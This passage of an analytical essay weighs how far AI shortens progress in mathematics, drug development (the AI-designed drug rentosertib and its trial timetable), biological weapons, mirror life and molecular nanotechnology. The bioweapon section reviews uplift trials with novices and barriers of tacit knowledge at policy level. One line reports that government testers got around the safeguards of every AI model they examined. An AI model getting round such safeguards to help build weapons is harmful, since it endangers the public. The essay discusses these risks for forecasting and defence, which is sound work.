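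There is better evidence of this kind for software. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In METR's first study, in March 2025, the best models succeeded at almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but at fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. Time horizons have grown a great deal since, so success now drops off at longer tasks. METR can relate success to task length because people have done the tasks and timed themselves. Open problems in mathematics have no such times, since nobody has solved them.

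### Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI

djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers, which a child can do with pencil and paper. Their successors solve problems that defeated generations of mathematicians. This would be very odd if a single scale of difficulty applied equally to people and AI. In the formula, s differs from problem to problem, which could happen for several reasons.

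An AI system has read far more widely than any person. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers built on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". A specialist in either problem might never have seen those papers. Part of the difficulty for people was knowing where to look, which is much easier for a system that has read the whole literature.

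People may also have been trying to prove something false. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture about distances, so they had less reason to look for the examples that refute it. A better informed or less biased searcher would not have needed all of the eighty years it stayed open. As with the bomb, the time people took gives an upper limit on the problem's intrinsic difficulty, and here that limit was far too high.

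The length of a proof is also less of an obstacle for an AI than for a person. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. No mathematician could write an argument of that size or hold it in mind. Much of it was padding, and other people soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Nobody knows yet whether there is a short proof that a person might have found.

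These differences make it hard for experts to predict the order of AI's results. In December 2025 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. That was a good forecast, though AI progressed a little faster than he expected. But Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reports that in October 2026 Tao thought AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved a few weeks later.

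The result also depends on what counts as finishing. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, argued in an open letter in September that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for it. People may still need years to understand a proof that a computer has checked. If understanding is the goal, the project includes human reading and discussion, which faster AI can help with only by writing better explanations.

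### Problems that remain open

The hardest remaining case may be P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. The question was still open in early December 2026, even though AI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, the closest algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Specialists disagree about how long P versus NP will remain unsolved. Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, wrote in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Lance Fortnow, working in the same field and looking at the same run of AI results, sees no good approach and doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". After what happened to Tao's forecast, neither opinion deserves much confidence, though the problem has outlasted several others on the same prize list.

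Many less famous problems have also remained unsolved. More than two thirds of djbinder's top 100 were unresolved in early December. The October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by comparing problems in pairs, still included the Collatz and Goldbach conjectures, though both are easy to understand. Perhaps these problems need only a larger effort or a model a few months newer. Some may have no proof, and some calculations take more steps than any computer could perform. Until someone solves a problem, we can't tell whether it will take a long time or will never be solved.

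### From proofs to machines

OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one problem, and P was close to zero only because the data centres to run them already existed. If the company had needed to build them first, Navier–Stokes would have taken years.

An AI working on mathematics can also try a thousand arguments, discard the bad ones and use Lean to check whether the survivor is correct, without using up materials or waiting for anything to grow, set or cool. Physicists have no such check for a new theory. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The failure is weak evidence, since the Navier–Stokes agents wrote more than 300 times as much. But if the attempt had produced several consistent theories, physicists would have needed experiments to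 choose between them.

Even a theorem about a practical problem can be far from yielding a useful product. The October release included a method of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) in fewer steps than any earlier method. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the world's computing, but the new method saves steps only when the matrices are enormous. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had found a case where it was faster in practice.

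Success in mathematics has been a poor guide to other abilities before. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. AI reached the gold standard in 2025 but still could not do many of the jobs that people do. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, now calls Sanderson's answer wise and correct.

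## A new medicine, from design to approval

A computer can also help to find a new medicine, but nobody knows whether the medicine works until patients have taken it for long enough. AI has already made the search for new drugs much faster, so drug development gives some idea of how much time a faster search saves overall.

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue slowly builds up in the lungs. Patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, which is developing the drug, used AI both to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule.

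### Rentosertib's timetable

Insilico's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. One program ranked possible target proteins by combining gene activity in diseased lungs, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of research papers, trial records and grant applications. It ranked a protein called TNIK first, although nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this disease. A second program designed small molecules to fit into a pocket on TNIK and block it. Chemists made the most promising ones and found that they blocked TNIK well but dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver tests, so the team had to improve them.

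Insilico Medicine began the search in about September 2019 and chose its molecule in December 2020. Its *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) puts the cost of this stage at about $2.6 million. Some of the time went on laboratory work, since Insilico usually makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules for each drug. Eight healthy volunteers in Australia took a tiny dose in November 2021. Phase 1, which tests safety and dosage, began in February 2022 and involved 78 healthy people.

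Patients first took the drug in Phase 2a, which started in June 2023. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98 ml in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group.

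This result is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these puts the drug's advantage between about −10 and 250 ml, so chance could explain it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, when Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it gave the placebo group's loss as 62 ml, three times the figure it later published. With groups this small, a few patients or a different method of analysis can change the average a lot.

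Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug in Phase 3, the large trial on which regulators mainly base their decision. The company calls it the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028, get results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. If it meets these dates, the whole project will have taken eleven years.

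| Stage | Dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | Sept 2019 – Dec 2020 | 15 | 11% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | Dec 2020 – Nov 2021 | 11 | 8% |
| First human dose to end of Phase 2a | Nov 2021 – Aug 2024 | 33 | 25% |
| Between Phase 2a and Phase 3 | Aug 2024 – Sept 2026 | 25 | 19% |
| Phase 3 (planned) | Sept 2026 – Dec 2029 | 39 | 30% |
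| Application and approval (planned) | Dec 2029 – Sept 2030 | 9 | 7% |

Discovery took 11% of the total time, and human trials (two rows combined) take 55%. If AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, approval would come in mid-2029 instead of September 2030.

AI has probably saved at least that much already. Insilico says this stage traditionally takes two and a half to four years, so without AI the project might have taken fifteen months to almost three years longer. The comparison is the company's own, but even the larger saving would shorten the project by only a fifth. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI helps a great deal up to the choice of a molecule, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

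### What sets the length of a trial

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take more than three years, even though each patient takes the drug for only one. Recruitment takes up most of that time. The company has allowed 26 months to find 320 patients, and Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* puts the number of hospitals at 47. Each hospital therefore needs to find only about one patient every four months, but the disease is rare, and patients must be over 40 and have reduced lung capacity.

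The disease also progresses gradually, so a drug's effect takes time to show. In an earlier Phase 3 trial of another drug, patients on placebo lost 215 ml of lung capacity in a year, according to *Emerging Concepts in Therapeutic Interventions for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. If the decline were steady, a drug that halved it would preserve about 107 ml after a year but only about 25 ml after twelve weeks.

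Small differences are hard to detect because patients vary so much. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, and the drug makes an average difference of d, a trial needs roughly

n = 16(σ/d)²

patients in each of two groups. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The confidence intervals from Phase 2a imply that σ was about 200 ml. A difference of 100 ml would then require 64 patients per group, and a difference of 50 ml would require 256. With 18 per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 190 ml or more.

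A trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, and recruiting them takes longer. This is one reason so many trials of modestly useful drugs are large and slow.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Covid-19 vaccines show how fast testing can go when almost everyone wants it to. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government scientists settled the sequence of their vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, Phase 3 began on 27 July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

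The two days of design slightly understate the work involved, because researchers started with unusually good knowledge. They had already spent years learning how to deliver such instructions to cells, and work on related viruses had shown them which protein to use. Even so, designing this particular vaccine took less than 1% of the time between the genome and the authorisation.

Money and urgency removed most of the usual waiting. The US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. Moderna prepared later trials while earlier ones were still running, and started Phase 3 about four months after the first human dose, whereas Insilico needed almost five years. Moderna recruited 30,000 people in three months, helped by enormous public interest.

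Volunteers in the trial still needed two doses four weeks apart and then about two weeks to build up immunity. After that, enough of them had to catch Covid-19 for the researchers to compare the groups. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, against 11 in the vaccine group. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Phase 3 and the final review took almost five months, even though the vaccine worked extremely well and the virus was spreading fast.

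Similar urgency could shorten rentosertib's timetable a lot. Suppose Insilico had needed a year to get from choosing the molecule to Phase 3, three months to recruit 320 patients at several hundred hospitals, a year to treat the last of them, and two months to get approval. The drug would have been ready about two and a half years after that choice, instead of almost ten. On these guesses, about seven of the ten years depend on money, organisation and priorities. AI might help with those, but a government could do much the same without it, and neither could shorten the year of treatment.

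### Amodei's forecast for biology

The best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI. He has also worked as a biologist, and the essay discusses at length what intelligence can't do.

Amodei lists five limits on what very capable AI can do. First, cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very able AI could predict them only a little further ahead than people can. Fourth, laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone restrict what AI can do. Fifth, nobody can break the laws of physics.

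He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, perhaps by inventing tests on cells that replace experiments on animals. He forecasts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin once there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of important discoveries, roughly one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. With more researchers of the highest ability, such discoveries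 might therefore come ten times as often.

Amodei thinks difficulty will still matter. He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and improve them. In the formula T = C/s + P, he agrees with Denain and Ho that P would remain but believes it could be small.

How small it could be depends largely on clinical trials. Amodei assumes that a very good drug could go through the whole process in about a year and that developers would need only "a few tries". Three tries in a row would then fit easily into his 5 to 10 years. At rentosertib's pace of almost ten years from choosing a molecule to approval, there would barely be time for one try.

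He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure their benefits. The formula for trial size supports this argument. If rentosertib's effect were twice as large as its Phase 3 trial was built to detect, 80 patients would be enough instead of 320. At the planned rate, recruitment would take six or seven months instead of 26, and the whole trial about 20 months instead of 39.

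Such a small trial would miss many side effects. If 40 of the 80 patients took the drug, a serious side effect that affects one person in a hundred would have a two-in-three chance of not appearing. Regulators might accept that risk in a drug for a deadly disease, but they would be unlikely to accept it in one that healthy people take for decades.

### Replies from drug developers

In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will help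 people, and about 84% of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases.

Trials of osteoporosis drugs are still among the slowest. They typically involve 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough participants to break a bone. A trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two new osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

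This is good evidence that reliable candidates alone don't make trials short. It is less convincing against Amodei's point about large effects. If a drug prevented almost every fracture, a much smaller trial could show that it worked, as one would have for the Covid-19 vaccine. Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Researchers would still have to wait for people in the comparison group to break bones.

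There is also little evidence so far that AI-designed drugs work more often than other drugs. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG, which found that 80 to 90% of AI-designed drugs passed Phase 1 but only about 40% passed Phase 2, which is similar to the industry's usual Phase 2 rate. Xu and colleagues make the same point about Phase 2 in their paper on rentosertib.

Good results in Phase 1 followed by ordinary ones in Phase 2 are roughly what we would expect if AI had become better at chemistry but not at understanding disease. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and Phase 2 begins to test whether blocking the chosen target helps patients. *Sources & Evidence* cites an analysis of Phase 3 failures between 2007 and 2010, in which 66% were due to lack of benefit and 21% to safety problems. But the BCG figure covers few drugs, which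 came from much weaker AI systems than those of 2026, so it may be a poor predictor of how future AI-designed drugs will do.

More drug candidates have not led to more medicines either. *Uneven Frontiers*, by Formation Bio, reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled, while American regulators still approve about 50 new ones a year. Formation Bio's business is running trials more efficiently, so it has reason to stress this problem. But if discovery had been the main obstacle, approvals should have risen.

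### Could trials be shorter?

Better candidates could save the most time by avoiding failed trials. Researchers spent two decades on unsuccessful trials for pulmonary fibrosis before regulators approved the first two effective drugs in 2014, and few others have succeeded in Phase 3 since. A builder who could pick the right target the first time might have saved much of that time without making any trial faster. This is the best argument for Amodei's forecast, because better thinking would reduce the number of physical steps.

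However, an AI might not be able to learn which targets matter by reasoning alone. Teslo points out that most drug-discovery systems learn from cells and animals, whose responses only imperfectly predict those of people. Better predictions would need more data from patients, and most of those data come from trials. She therefore wants many more small early trials, with simpler rules for starting them.

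Another way to save time is to use a surrogate, a measure that changes early and predicts the outcome patients care about. Trials already use lung capacity as a surrogate for survival, since waiting for deaths would be impractical. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) discusses measuring lung capacity after three months instead of twelve. A fall of 5.7% in three months predicts death about as well as a fall of 10% in a year. But a three-month trial would need about twice as many patients, and the benefit might not last.

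Several drugs have shown early promise and then disappointed researchers. Ziritaxestat looked about as good as rentosertib after 12 weeks in a trial with 23 patients. *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* reports that lung capacity rose by 25 ml with the drug and fell by 70 ml with the placebo. Two Phase 3 trials with 1,306 patients then found no benefit and more deaths among those who took the drug. Pamufetinib, another candidate, slowed the loss of lung capacity for ten weeks, so a ten-week trial would have suggested that it worked. But *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports that after week 16 the patients on the higher dose got worse faster and ended up with less lung capacity than the comparison group.

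Data from past patients could replace some of the people who now take a placebo in trials. Spagnolo and Maher describe researchers who tried to recreate one trial's placebo group from existing data. Patients from older trials matched it closely, but those from a patient registry and ordinary medical records did not. If this worked for rentosertib, Insilico might need only the 160 or so patients who take the drug, which would cut recruitment from 26 months to 13. AI can also read lung scans to identify patients whose disease will progress quickly. Enrolling only those patients would reveal the drug's effect in a smaller group, but hospitals would have fewer suitable patients.

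Both methods reduce the number of people in a trial, but those who take the drug must still take it long enough for its effects to appear. A simulation could replace these people only if it could predict how a new molecule affects a whole human body over a year. Amodei thinks AI might develop simulations that reduce the number of trials. But nobody could trust such a simulation with a new kind of drug until researchers had compared many of its predictions with what happened to real patients.

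Drugs against ageing would be the hardest to test. Amodei's list of what AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years includes doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. An AI might design a suitable drug in an afternoon, but it would take decades to see whether people who took it lived longer. Amodei suggests that the most important thing missing may be a reliable early measure of ageing. Researchers would need to know that a change in this measure leads to a longer life, and the most direct way to find out is to follow people for the rest of their lives.

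## Biological weapons

In their Epoch AI essay, Denain and Ho name "super bioweapons" among the technologies whose difficulty people rarely work out. They don't define the term, but it presumably means something far more harmful than any existing biological weapon. The evidence on difficulty comes from past weapons programmes and from recent trials of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, and nearly all of it concerns known threats.

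The Manhattan Project became an industrial undertaking because it needed fissile material, and governments can still slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling that material. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biology has no equivalent, and they think the main obstacle for an untrained person is often skill.

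AI could therefore remove more of the difficulty of building biological weapons than of building nuclear weapons. Knowledge and planning belong to C in the formula T = C/s + P, and biological weapons don't require the vast factories that would make P large. Skill is harder to assign to either term, because people acquire it by repeating physical work and making mistakes, which takes time however good the teacher is.

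### Past programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. It began in the late 1920s, grew enormously in the 1970s in breach of a treaty the Soviet government had signed, and continued until about 1992. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

These figures are a poor guide to the minimum effort needed. The programme had many projects, and a government that can hide a workforce of that size has little reason to economise.

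Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but is not known to have harmed anyone with them. Its members killed people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, so a lack of will does not explain the biological failures.

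In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues from the American and Soviet programmes that gathering the right information and expertise was not enough. Much of what a laboratory needs is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together, so the result depended heavily on how managers organised the work. Secrecy hinders this exchange by limiting who can learn from whom. She finds the same obstacles in the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Hymans reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons.

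Many specialists had expected biological weapons to be easier. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes a "standard narrative" in which advances in science had made the necessary skills much simpler, and admits to presenting it in countless lectures. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No biological attack of that kind took place. This is weak evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, because perhaps few people with the necessary ability wanted to carry one out.

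### Objections to the tacit-knowledge thesis

There have been few biological weapons programmes, and governments kept most of their details secret, so it is even harder to judge fairly how well they were managed than in Hymans's nuclear cases. Aum Shinrikyo was a very strange organisation, and we can't infer from its failure alone how a well-run group would have done.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks and pandemics. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks alone, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic laboratory competence is not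 rare. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they warn security specialists not to rely on inexperience in general as a safeguard.

This is a fair criticism of how people use the thesis, but much of the thesis itself is unaffected. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was writing about whole programmes, in which many people had to work together for years. Showing that individuals can learn laboratory techniques quickly doesn't show that such a programme would succeed.

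AI would also affect each kind of tacit knowledge differently. Some of it is knowledge that an expert could explain but nobody has written down, and an AI that had read enough, or watched enough experiments, might supply it. Some is manual skill, which the learner has to practise. Some is spread across a team, so no single person has all of it, and it can disappear when the team breaks up.

AIs that worked through robots would still have to learn manual skills by trial and error. But once one of them had learned a skill, developers could copy that skill to all the others, which no human laboratory can do with its staff. A team of copies would also lose less when a member left. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's barriers may therefore be strong for human organisations but much weaker for the AI civilisation in Cotra's forecast. Only part of the difficulty Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is intrinsic to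 the technology, and the rest depends on who is building it.

### Trials with beginners

Early studies of AI and biological weapons, in 2023 and 2024, mostly tested planning on paper. In 2024, for example, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. The models they used are long out of date, and a written plan doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out.

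For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory and had 156 hours of laboratory time over eight weeks to attempt standard tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

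Before the results were known to anyone, experts and experienced forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete the core tasks. The researchers had made their own, more optimistic assumptions when they chose the size of the trial:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
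| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters had expected.

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. On one of the more basic tasks, 69% of its members succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the AI of mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices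 who completed complex laboratory work, though it may have helped modestly.

The same models did extremely well on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts, unlike novices, know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Novices may also learn more from watching than from reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

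A later analysis suggests that the AI models' advice was also worse than it seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The original results implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices at a planning stage that needed only a computer. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate among those people was therefore 41%, not 21%.

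So some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill came from poor thinking, which better AI can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, because of poor technique, lack of time or something else that a better plan would not have fixed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos, in which they asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers call their results consistent with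 a real benefit but think measuring it would require more people.

The researchers also noticed that an AI can have a poor understanding of a room it isn't in. While designing the study, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported more positive results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The report also describes unpublished studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in their larger trial. AISI's laboratory studies are hard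 to weigh without their figures, but the planning result fits the other evidence that AI helps more with thinking than with manual work.

Every model in these trials is now more than a year old, so a repeat with current ones might well find a larger effect. Even then, the overall danger might not grow in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that much of the risk came from people who already have the skills, or depended on other things laboratory trials do not measure.

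The trials also left out much of what a real project would involve. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so even the few who finished did not show that they could do the whole project on their own.

### Known threats and new ones

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI may help organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI adds to their existing expertise but does not replace the need for it. According to the article, beginners are most likely to attempt something that already exists, while designing an entirely new threat is a longer-term concern that involves highly trained researchers.

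The trials provide very little evidence about how difficult it would be to develop a super bioweapon, because they measured whether beginners could reproduce work that specialists do routinely. A super bioweapon would be new, so developing one would require research. The AIs in Cotra's forecast would do research better than any human, so a student's failure with a chatbot in eight weeks is no evidence that those AIs would fail.

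Even if AI made known biological threats easy to reproduce, it might not bring much worse ones any closer. Unlike an inventor, someone who copies an existing thing knows from the start that it is possible. As with Bostrom's "easy nukes", nobody can tell beforehand whether biological weapons far worse than any we know of are possible.

AI has already designed new viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work announced in August 2026 by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, in which 16 AI-generated designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. This is good evidence that AI can do original design work in biology. But the scientists learned which designs worked by making and testing them, and predicting how something new would affect people is much harder. Drug developers have not solved that problem, even with plenty of money and legal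 access to volunteers.

Better defences would also make it harder to build a biological weapon with a given effect. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will try to prevent AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It will also use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, though new vaccines would still have to go through trials.

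### An estimate for mirror life

Scientists have publicly tried at least once to estimate how far off a dangerous new biological technology is. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) considers organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in known life, which would differ from ordinary molecules as a left hand differs from a right. Nobody has made such an organism, and evolution could not turn an ordinary one into it step by step, so the first mirror bacterium would have to come from a laboratory.

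In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned that it could do unprecedented and irreversible harm, by accident or through misuse. They judged that the ability to make it was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them estimated in Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away, or between about 2034 and 2054.

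Later articles have mostly repeated this estimate. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the scientists' figure as "at least a decade", and PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству* attributes a similar one to the United Nations' scientific advisory board. The blog post *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* notes that the timing is disputed, with some people expecting mirror life sooner.

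A mirror bacterium is a concrete technology of the kind Denain and Ho ask forecasters to choose, but the 2024 article makes no explicit assumption about AI. It also does not divide the decade into thinking and physical work, so readers cannot tell how much time faster thinking could save. The estimate also reflects the funding and number of researchers the field was likely to have, so some of the ten years may not be due to intrinsic difficulty.

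Adamala and colleagues treat the difficulty of making mirror bacteria as something policy can affect. They recommend that nobody create the bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also want rules to ensure that anyone who tried would face several scientifically challenging, expensive and slow steps. AI companies can add difficulty too, by building safeguards into their models. AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the expert time required rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

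## Molecular nanotechnology

Someone building a mirror bacterium could copy the layout of an ordinary one, but the machines that molecular nanotechnology would require have no existing model to copy, so their builder would have to design them from scratch.

Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary atoms very well, so in principle a computer could predict what any arrangement of atoms will do without anyone having to build it. In the formula T = C/s + P, this would move much of the work from P to C, where faster thinking helps. The main dispute about how soon AI could build such machines is whether this can happen in practice.

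### Drexler's proposal

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products molecule by molecule. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* supported the idea with detailed calculations. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random until some react. In Drexler's scheme, called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would press a reactive group of atoms against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss mechanosynthesis in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand.

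Many such arms working together would form a nanofactory, which could make a wide range of products, including more nanofactories. Yudkowsky and Soares report that, by Drexler's calculations, the number of factories could double every hour. Drexler's designs for parts include a set of gears with only about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1998 Robert Freitas, who works on medical uses of the idea, designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond-like pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells.

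Unlike molecular nanotechnology, most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is made by adding and removing atoms in bulk, without choosing where each one goes. These products include chips, coatings and powders with very fine structure. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which the Foresight Institute has put online, Drexler and two co-authors compare chip-making tools to bulldozers, which can't make a wristwatch but might help to build the watch factory.

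Living cells are the best evidence that some molecular machinery is possible. Every cell contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and join small molecules in the right order to make proteins. Kinesin carries loads along fibres inside the cell at up to 200 steps a second. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day, so self-copying molecular factories evidently don't break any law of physics.

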